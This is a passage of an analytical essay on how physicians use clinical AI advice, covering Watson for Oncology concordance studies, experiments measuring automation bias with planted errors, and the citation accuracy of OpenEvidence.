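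An experiment in the Netherlands supports his explanation. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) asked Watson for chemotherapy advice on 190 invented patients who had just had surgery for colon cancer. In 36% of cases Watson recommended chemotherapy that Dutch guidelines did not, and in another 51% it listed such chemotherapy for consideration. When the researchers compared the same advice with American guidelines, they found neither discrepancy. A Dutch hospital and an American one could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same advice.

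Some disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. Chinese doctors could not prescribe certain drugs that Watson recommended because they were not sold in China, and they often started with chemotherapy because their patients could not afford trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug. In one Chinese study of lung cancer that Zhou and colleagues discuss, the researchers estimated that adding two locally used drugs to Watson's options would raise agreement from 65.8% to 93.2% without changing any patient's treatment.

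### What a concordance rate can establish

A concordance rate does not separate cases where Watson is right from cases where it is wrong. When Watson and a board agree, both may be right or both may be wrong, and shared error is a serious possibility if they learned from the same guidelines. When they disagree, Watson's recommendation may be better or worse than the board's.

But the agreement rate does limit how much Watson's accuracy can differ from the doctors'. Suppose a tumour board chooses the right treatment for 85 patients in 100, and Watson's first choice matches the board's for 90. Their accuracy can differ only on the other 10 patients, so Watson must be right for between 75 and 95. A hospital that trusts the board therefore learns that Watson is neither much worse nor much better than the board. At 33% agreement, the limits are too wide to be useful. If each patient had only one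 right treatment, Watson could be right for at most 48 of the 100. But oncologists often regard two or three treatments as acceptable, and the Danish doctors accepted many that they would not have chosen, so the real maximum could be higher.

IBM drew favourable conclusions from both high and low rates of agreement. Andrew Norden, the IBM executive whose internal slides would list unsafe recommendations the following summer, said that the Manipal study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, he still took the 90% figure as validation that the system was useful. Where agreement was only 45%, IBM wrote in its blog post that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden good advice to suit a patient's circumstances. In 2017 Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* added that perfect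 agreement would leave little value in using AI, and reported that Norden attributed a 49% rate for stomach cancer in South Korea to different guidelines. Each explanation may be true, but if no rate would have counted as evidence against Watson, IBM should not have treated a high rate as support.

The best argument from concordance is more modest than IBM's. If Watson usually gives the answer Manipal's board would have given, it could help patients whose cases the board never discusses, and patients at hospitals with no specialists, without being any better than the board. Somashekhar told the STAT reporters that for every case the board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Watson took a median of 40 seconds per case. This argument depends on agreement about the treatment a doctor would pick. If a generalist simply follows a green recommendation, the 46%, not the 93%, gives a rough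 idea of how often the patient would get the treatment the board had chosen.

One study examined whether agreement was linked to survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, followed 235 patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. All of them received the treatment the hospital's doctors advised, and Watson rated that treatment acceptable in 54.5% of cases. Those patients survived for 30.0 months on average, and the others for 16.4. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for cancer stage and a few other factors.

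Watson's preferences may not have caused the gap of more than a year. Of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match, 55 had received SOX, a drug combination that is common in China and that Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues describe SOX as about as safe and effective as the alternatives and suggest adding it to Watson, which would raise agreement to 77.9%. If they are right about SOX, it can hardly explain why so many of these patients died sooner. Patients with more advanced cancer were also less likely to receive a treatment Watson accepted, and doctors often depart from standard treatment for reasons that adjusting for a few factors would miss.

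### The blinded comparison in Bangkok

Researchers at Bumrungrad, a Bangkok hospital that adopted Watson early, tried to find out which was right when Watson and the hospital's doctors disagreed. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme et al., 2021) covered 276 patients whose doctors had chosen a treatment in 2017 or 2018 without consulting Watson. Staff later entered the cases into Watson and paired each doctor's choice with a green (recommended) option available in Thailand. This gave 313 pairs, because Watson sometimes recommended more than one treatment. When the two treatments in a pair differed, a panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital judged both without knowing which was Watson's.

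| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, which the panel did not review | 166 |
| Both acceptable, neither preferred | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctors' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the doctors' acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

If the identical treatments were all acceptable, the doctors had chosen an acceptable treatment in 266 pairs (85%) and Watson in 238 (76%). Replacing every doctor's choice with Watson's would have made the treatment worse more often than better. Always picking the better of the two would have given an acceptable treatment in 285 pairs (91%), so Watson could have helped these doctors if they could tell when to follow it. For breast cancer, the panel rejected about as many of the doctors' treatments as of Watson's, but for lung cancer it rejected 24 of Watson's 88 and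 only 9 of the doctors'.

The blinding improves on Manipal's method because the panel could not favour colleagues on purpose. The panel also found 28 pairs in which both treatments were wrong, including a case of rectal cancer for which both were out of date. An ordinary concordance study would have counted any such pair as a success if the two treatments had matched. The panel never saw the 166 identical pairs, so some of those may contain shared mistakes too.

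The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with Bumrungrad's own practices, which favoured the doctors, because a treatment could fail for being unusual there rather than for being bad for the patient. Watson may also have had an advantage, because the panel judged in 2019 and rejected some older treatments that had been normal when the doctors chose them. IBM paid for the study, which makes the unflattering result for Watson more credible.

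### The Hackensack experiment

None of the research above shows what doctors do after reading Watson's advice. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) tested this at a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey. The research team included staff from IBM and from Cota, a company whose data on past patients appeared beside Watson's options. Norden, who had left IBM in August 2017, was also an author.

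The researchers drew 88 cases of breast cancer in postmenopausal women at random from the centre's records. Three breast cancer specialists and ten other oncologists, six of whom treated blood cancers, wrote down how they would treat the patients. They then chose again for a selection of the cases after seeing Watson's options, the treatments that similar patients had most often received, and how long those patients had survived.

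| Doctors | Judgements | Choices Watson accepted, before | After | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 78 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Other solid-tumour oncologists | 105 | 75.2% | 91.4% | 39.0% |
| Blood cancer specialists | 234 | 75.6% | 97.0% | 39.3% |

The ten non-specialists chose a green or orange option 75.5% of the time before seeing Watson and 95.3% afterwards. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Watson "was able to improve treatment decisions among breast cancer novices".

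They counted a decision as good if Watson accepted it. A doctor who copied a green option every time would score 100%, even if Watson were wrong about half the patients. A rising score therefore shows that the doctors agreed with Watson more often. Calling this an improvement also requires evidence that Watson's options were better than the ones the doctors gave up.

Before seeing Watson's advice, the specialists chose an option that Watson rated acceptable in 87.9% of their 223 judgements, so a non-specialist who moved towards Watson was probably, on average, also moving towards the specialists. A haematologist who seldom treats breast cancer might well have forgotten a standard drug combination and recognised it on the screen. At least some of the changes were probably for the better.

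But in the remaining 12.1% of judgements, the specialists chose a treatment that Watson marked "not recommended". If the non-specialists had ended up doing so at the same rate, on a similar mix of cases, about 41 of their 339 final choices would have been ones Watson rejected. The actual number was 16, down from 83 at the start. A little over three fifths of that fall would have brought them level with the specialists. This rough arithmetic suggests that the non-specialists accepted some advice that their specialist colleagues would have turned down. The blood cancer doctors, whose daily work was furthest from breast cancer, ended up agreeing with Watson most.

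Seven of the 88 cases accounted for 59% of the specialists' objections. In one, Watson recommended hormone treatment for an 85-year-old woman with cancer in five lymph nodes, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy. In another, Watson recommended chemotherapy for a 77-year-old with a small early tumour, but two specialists preferred hormone treatment. During earlier testing, the centre's oncologists had noticed that Watson's recommendations for older women tended to be more aggressive than their own.

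The specialists may have been wrong in some of these cases. In two of the seven, a specialist chose hormone treatment for a tumour that the paper lists as having no hormone receptors, and such drugs do not normally work on those tumours. Either the list contains an error or Watson's advice was better. One of the three specialists had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where Watson's trainers worked, and chose green options in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for the other two. With so few doctors, the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if Watson's colours partly reflected that hospital's habits.

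McNamara and colleagues also looked up the most common treatment for similar patients in Cota's database of nearly 15,000 people with breast cancer. In 17 of the 88 cases, Watson did not recommend that treatment. They interpret this as a sign that doctors need decision support, but it could equally mean that Watson departs from ordinary practice. Deciding between these interpretations would again require knowing whose treatment was better.

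### Learning, justified deference or overreliance

McNamara and colleagues' data show when a non-specialist switched from a treatment that Watson marked red to one it marked green, but not why she switched or whether the new treatment was better. She may have learned something, for example that patients with small tumours and certain test results do just as well without chemotherapy. She may have understood nothing new but judged, sensibly, that a system trained by breast cancer specialists was more likely to be right than she was. Or she may have given up a good treatment for a worse one just because Watson marked the worse one green.

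Overreliance can also overlap with reasonable deference. A haematologist, like the generalists in Ulaanbaatar, may do best by always following Watson, even though this means accepting its mistakes. But in Bangkok, always accepting Watson's recommendations would have lowered the share of acceptable treatments, so a policy that helps a haematologist can worsen the treatment choices of a hospital's own cancer specialists.

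The percentages imply that the non-specialists changed about 133 decisions, but only 83 of their first choices had been red, so at least 50 changes must have been from treatments Watson had not marked red. Some doctors presumably moved from orange to green, and others may have swapped one green option for another after seeing the survival figures. The published totals do not show whether the new treatments were better or just more prominent.

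It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to Watson. Every doctor answered first without it and then with it, and there was no control group who thought about the case a second time or looked it up in a guideline instead. The specialists' 6.4% roughly indicates how often people change their minds on a second look, but doctors who feel less sure of their first answer probably do so more often. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors had less time for research than they might have taken in practice. A haematologist with ten minutes and the American guidelines might have made many of the same corrections without Watson.

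Specialists elsewhere held more firmly to their own views. The Hospitalist reported on a study by Fengrui Xu and colleagues in which ten Chinese oncologists agreed with Watson about half the time on high-risk breast cancer. After seeing its options, they changed only 5% of their decisions. This low rate doesn't show whether they had good reasons to reject most of the options that differed from their own plans or were too stubborn to benefit from Watson.

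Manipal's researchers came closer to observing learning, because they asked for reasons. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, reports that the tumour board changed 136 of 1,000 decisions after seeing Watson's advice and evidence. In 55% of these cases, the board said that Watson had supplied recent evidence for a newer treatment. If the board could name the new evidence, it probably did more than defer. But the abstract calls all 136 changes an "incremental advantage", although nobody independent had checked whether the new treatments were better. Dr Kang's experience with the taxane also shows that Watson's evidence did not always fit the patient.

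A few more steps at Hackensack would have helped to tell the explanations apart. The researchers could have given the non-specialists new cases a month later, without Watson, to see whether they had learned anything. They could also have reported what the non-specialists did in the seven disputed cases, and asked outside specialists to judge the first and final choices blind, as the panel in Bangkok did. Overreliance is harder to measure with real recommendations, because the researchers must know which ones are wrong, and the surest way to know is to insert the errors deliberately.

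## Experiments in which physicians received wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure overreliance by giving doctors advice with known errors in it and counting how many the doctors catch.

Researchers ran such experiments before chatbots existed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors working alone would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases, they would make about 25 with the wrong advice. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

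Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that people with a single task, typically diagnosis, also over-rely on machines if the output is hard to check. Few of the studies they reviewed had tested the effect against a control group, so this finding is tentative. Many researchers had previously thought that over-reliance occurred mainly when people were doing several tasks at once, as pilots do. In their prescribing study, Lyell and colleagues add that highly accurate software makes people less likely to notice its remaining errors, and that some people follow wrong advice even after opening the reference that contradicts it.

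### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources was optional.

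Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to spot them. Three other physicians scored each participant's list of possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in.

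The physicians whose AI advice contained errors scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the advice in the group with errors was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the physicians given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases, 29 percentage points below the control group. Some of them probably never saw the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted it, they lowered those physicians' accuracy on the altered cases by about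 41 points.

All participants had taken the training and both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped or whether physicians would have done better without the advice. But 20 hours of training, much more than most doctors are likely to get, did not stop physicians from following AI errors they should have been able to spot.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three cases for every physician. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a rating that averaged three language models' assessments of the recommendation. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others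 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A traffic light for each case distinguishes one answer from another, which a track record cannot do. But the trial may overstate the benefit, because people, not a language model, had introduced the errors that the three models checked. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well share it and rate the answer green. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the benefit may have come from either.

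### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Wrong information from any source might have the effect seen in the first trial. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also settle on the wrong diagnosis. Nobody in the trial by Qazi and colleagues received the same errors from a human, so it may have measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general.

An older experiment can be used to test the objection. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 265 physicians in the United States and Canada, of whom 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Doctors in those two fields often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts prepared all of the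 advice, but it was labelled as coming from an AI system for half of the physicians, chosen at random, and from an experienced radiologist for the rest.

Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses or those of the other physicians. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice among radiologists, and 38 points lower among the other physicians.

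So the objection is largely correct. Doctors also follow bad advice from people, and labeling advice as AI does not seem to make them much more likely to follow it. The estimates are imprecise, so the label could still have a modest effect. But as Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors tend to ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and they can question the answer. Software may show its suggestion first, leading the doctor to look for signs that fit it.

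Gaube and colleagues also conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, the shares were 42% and 17%. But each physician saw only two such cases, so most of this variation could be luck. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled in each case, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% both right. The same calculation for the other physicians, who were misled more often, gives 39% and 14%. A hospital could not safely use such a short test to identify the staff who need protecting.

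Physicians felt less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, even though many had followed the bad advice. If doctors treat lower confidence as a reason to look again, it could help them catch errors.

### Explanations that persuade in both directions

The advice in Gaube's experiment was brief. A chatbot also gives reasons, and a doctor might hope to spot a wrong answer by reading them. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions.

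The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right choice. They then saw GPT-4o's recommendation, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. They earned more money for giving high probabilities to the right drug. The wrong recommendations were errors GPT-4o had actually made. It had answered 73.4% of the 817 questions in the test bank correctly. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

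Accuracy in this experiment means the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The explanations pulled students towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they did not help students tell good advice from bad. Accuracy still rose by 3.3 points overall because students deferred more to an AI that was more accurate than they were and was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. At that level, the gain from right advice (0.44 × 6.3) is about equal to the loss from wrong advice (0.56 × 4.9).

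Khanna and colleagues trace this to the way language models write. Let R mean that the recommendation is right and E that its explanation sounds convincing. On reading a convincing explanation, a student should update as follows:

odds of R after reading E = odds of R before × P(E | R) / P(E | not R)

If a model writes equally convincing reasons for its right and wrong recommendations, the fraction equals 1 and the reasons do not change the odds that a recommendation is right, just as when one adviser repeats another. At 73.4% accuracy the odds are about 2.8 to 1, and they should stay there after the student reads a well-written paragraph. A student who takes good writing as a sign of good judgement and doubles the odds will be 85% confident. Human experts often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, so the quality of their explanations can help show whether they are right, but students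 who judge a chatbot the same way will trust it too much.

One question described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, moderately raised cholesterol and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the best drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation was that atorvastatin protects patients with heart disease and that fenofibrate works better on triglycerides. The same facts could have been used to recommend fenofibrate, so a student can't judge the argument without already knowing which of the two problems a doctor should treat first.

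Khanna's model assumes that right and wrong explanations are equally persuasive, but the published results do not directly measure this. Wrong explanations may contain mistakes that a specialist would notice, but the students' knowledge gave them limited protection. When the AI recommended a wrong drug to students who had started with the right one, they ended up assigning the right drug a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong, so explanations may weaken the unease that Gaube's physicians felt.

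Showing the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation, though the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities made this harm worse. But among students who saw an explanation, those who also saw probabilities still gave the right drug 11.6% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation. The probabilities therefore helped a little when the AI was wrong, and the explanations removed much of that benefit. When the AI was right, students who saw probabilities did slightly worse.

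Other experiments have found explanations similarly unhelpful against errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer first and its step-by-step reasoning afterwards. Biased answers held back their performance, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the estimates are very imprecise. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or negative but, like Gaube's radiologists, they could think poorly of advice without becoming much better at resisting it.

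### Learning from patients' outcomes

A doctor who cannot judge an AI's reasons might judge its track record instead, which Goldman thought was often a novice's best evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a much better chance to do this than they would have in a clinic. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 invented patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

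The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between 70 and 20. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

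| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians mostly followed the labels and still believed them at the end. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. They also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

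The physicians' own choices helped to hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and to 17 of the 30 labelled low. About 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would then recover, including those who recovered untreated. The AI would appear to have correctly picked the patients who would do well, but the first group would do better only because more of them received the drug. To see this, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients, which were equal in the two groups.

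Sixty patients also provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a physician starts out 90% confident that the labels are right, and assumes that correct labels would mean the drug cures 85% of highly sensitive patients and 55% of the others. The physician then sees 19 of 27 treated patients recover in the group labeled highly sensitive and 12 of 17 in the other. This result is about 15 times as likely if the true rate is 70% in both groups as it is if the labels are right, so the physician's confidence in the labels should fall from 90% to about 37%. A careful physician should therefore have doubted the labels, but could not have been sure they were wrong. Vinas and colleagues accept that participants probably assumed someone had already validated the system, which would make some reluctance to abandon it reasonable.

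The physicians in the second experiment had less excuse. Among patients labelled low, they gave the drug to about 11 and withheld it from about 19, and 70% of each group recovered. This gave them the comparison they needed, but they still rated the drug 47 out of 100. Aranzazu Vinas attributes this partly to causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated, and suggests training in critical thinking (DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026)).

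The task was artificial, with no medical histories and only one decision. The participants were recruited through an online survey platform and said they were doctors; specialists with research training might do better. But the problem with learning from one's own choices would be worse in a clinic. A doctor who always follows an AI never finds out what the alternative would have done. To find out, the doctor would have to give some patients a treatment the AI advises against. A doctor who trusts the AI will be unwilling to do that, and may have no right to do it outside a trial.

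A good record can also make a later error more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is right 80% of the time will get ten in a row right about one time in nine.

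### Compared with accepting every answer

Most of these experiments provide enough information to compare their results with the full-deference baseline. Some entries below are rough inferences. The Pakistan figures rest on the assumptions that the group with planted errors did as well on its unaltered cases as the control group did, and that the unaltered advice was always right. The X-ray figures are calculated from the shares of physicians who were right on both, one or neither of the cases with wrong advice. The mammogram figures cover the last 40 images.

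| Participants | Right when advice was right | Right when advice was wrong | Overall | Full deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians in Pakistan, planted errors | 90% | 62% | 76% | 50% |
| Radiologists, X-rays | 90% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Other physicians, X-rays | 75% | 38% | 66% | 75% |
| Medical students, no explanation | 87% | 14% | 68% | 73% |
| Medical students, explanation | 94% | 9% | 71% | 73% |
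| Least experienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% | 20% | 62% | 70% |
| Most experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82% | 46% | 71% | 70% |

Only practising physicians in Pakistan and experienced readers of images did better than they would have by accepting all of the AI's advice. The physicians in Pakistan did much better, but mainly because the researchers had made half of the advice wrong. If they had kept the same habits with an AI that was right more than about 87% of the time, they would have done better to accept everything. The medical students fell short partly because accuracy was scored as the probability they gave to the right drug. Under that scoring, even a student who sensibly put 73% on the AI's answer and spread the rest would have scored lower than one who accepted all of the advice.

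Planted errors also differ from the ones AI systems make on their own. Researchers may plant an error in a case that most doctors would otherwise get right, whereas an AI's own errors may fall on cases that doctors also find hard. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI that was wrong in 120 of them. They ended up with the AI's wrong answer 93 times, but they had also been wrong without its help in 81 of those cases and right in the other 12. Experiments with planted errors may therefore exaggerate the extra harm that a typical AI error does, even if doctors catch errors as seldom as those experiments suggest.

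Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six invented patients, half of them with access to a language model. The physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access would probably have gained more from deferring to the model than from a warning about automation bias.

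### When there is no answer of one's own

The physicians in these experiments were in a good position to catch the errors. In the Pakistan experiment, the control group chose the right diagnosis in nine cases out of ten, and the group whose AI advice contained planted errors had about 12 minutes and the usual references for each patient. But someone who asks an AI what 200 unread studies show often has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, and would have to read the studies to check it.

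Khanna's results suggest how much it matters to have one's own answer. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who had started with the right drug still chose it 35.7% of the time at the end, while those who had started with a wrong drug ended with the right one only 4.9% of the time. Suppose a physician asking about an unread literature corrects 5% of the AI's wrong answers, and the AI is right 90% of the time. The physician then does better than by always deferring only if they reject fewer than one in 180 of the AI's right answers. Few people are that selective, so a physician who feels uneasy about an answer will usually do better to look for more evidence than to replace it with a guess.

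Outcomes are even less useful for judging an AI's claim about a literature. The physicians in Vinas's study learned the result of every decision immediately and still misjudged the labels, whereas a doctor who prescribes drug A may see only a few patients' results over several months.

Citations might help physicians check an AI's answer, since the cited text comes from outside the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though the AI alone was right about 86% of the time on questions of this kind.

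In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the source passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, the results suggest that reading the sources can protect physicians from a wrong answer when the sources don't support it.

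That protection is weaker for a claim about a whole literature. Chanda and colleagues reason that no passage could truly have supported a wrong answer, because each question had one right answer. But a paper can truly support the claim that drug A is better even if most of the research, including papers the AI never retrieved, favors drug B. A physician who reads that paper carefully will correctly judge that it supports the AI's answer, and may then give up a correct belief that drug B is better.

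## OpenEvidence: what its citations let a physician check

Many American physicians now ask OpenEvidence, a free AI tool, what the medical research shows. It attaches references to its answers, and a physician can click on one to read the paper. Watson for Oncology also displayed articles, but its trainers had usually chosen the treatment before anyone looked for the articles. OpenEvidence finds its sources first and writes the answer from them, so a physician who opens its references can learn more about where an answer came from than Watson's articles allowed.

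### A free tool paid for by advertisers

In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the first large study of OpenEvidence's use. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), monthly use rose from 355 clinicians in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study covered 952,008 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had sent about 271 million questions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and Jeannot's *OpenEvidence* (2026) adds that JAMA's publisher licenses articles to the company.

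In January 2026 OpenEvidence said that more than 40% of American physicians used the tool on an average day, and that it had handled about 18 million consultations in December. These claims are consistent. If 40% is about 400,000 physicians, 18 million consultations works out to roughly one and a half per physician per day. The research firm Sacra reports that the company later claimed more than 50% of physicians used it daily.

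OpenEvidence is free for physicians, and makers of drugs and medical devices fund it by advertising on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at more than $100 million. In December 2026, the company also offered to connect the tool to any American health system's patient records without a licence fee, according to Pennic's *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (2026).

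Advertising is a reason for caution of the kind Goldman lists under interests and biases. A physician who sees an advertisement for drug A beside an answer favouring drug A cannot tell from the screen whether the two are connected. The references offer some protection, because the physician can look up an independent trial, and an advertiser can't change what that trial found.

### How an answer gets its references

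OpenEvidence uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a physician types a question, the software searches for relevant passages in a collection of medical texts, which EMARKETER puts at 35 million peer-reviewed items. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, and the software lists their sources as references.

A model that writes references without looking them up generates them from patterns in its training data. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes an earlier test of a chat tool built on GPT-4, in which the researchers could confirm the existence of only 60 of 162 references.

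Newer models invent fewer papers but may still cite the wrong ones. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a test in which researchers prompted language models for citations on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied 577 PubMed numbers, which identify papers in the main index of medical research. Of these, 15.3% belonged to relevant papers, 78.9% to real papers on unrelated subjects, and 5.9% to no paper at all, so someone who checked only that the papers existed would have accepted 94% of the citations. The mismatches are what one would expect if the model reproduced the numbers imperfectly, since a PubMed number with one wrong digit usually belongs to another paper.

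Retrieval should prevent most such errors, because the software can copy the reference from the record it found. But the language model still has to paraphrase the passage and combine it with others, and it may do either badly.

### The four failures, applied to OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence has nearly eliminated invented sources, one of the four ways a literature-scale claim can fail. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three attribution errors. If those prompts were typical, the true rate of fabrication is probably below one in 1,600, so a physician has little reason to check that its references exist.

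Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of studies published up to January 2026, lists interpretation errors despite accurate citations as one of the tool's limitations. For example, an answer might claim that drug A prevents more strokes than drug B, but cite a trial showing only that drug A lowers blood pressure more. The link would work and the journal might be excellent, even though the trial did not measure strokes.

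Researchers have directly tested whether the sources cited by other AI systems support their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes one such study, SourceCheckup. Answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had used retrieval. One reason is that an answer contains many statements. If each of 15 statements has a 95% chance of being supported by its source, only 46% of answers will be fully supported. A physician usually acts on one or two statements, so the 95% matters more to them than the 46%. But they need to know which source is cited for each statement, which a list at the end of the answer doesn't show.

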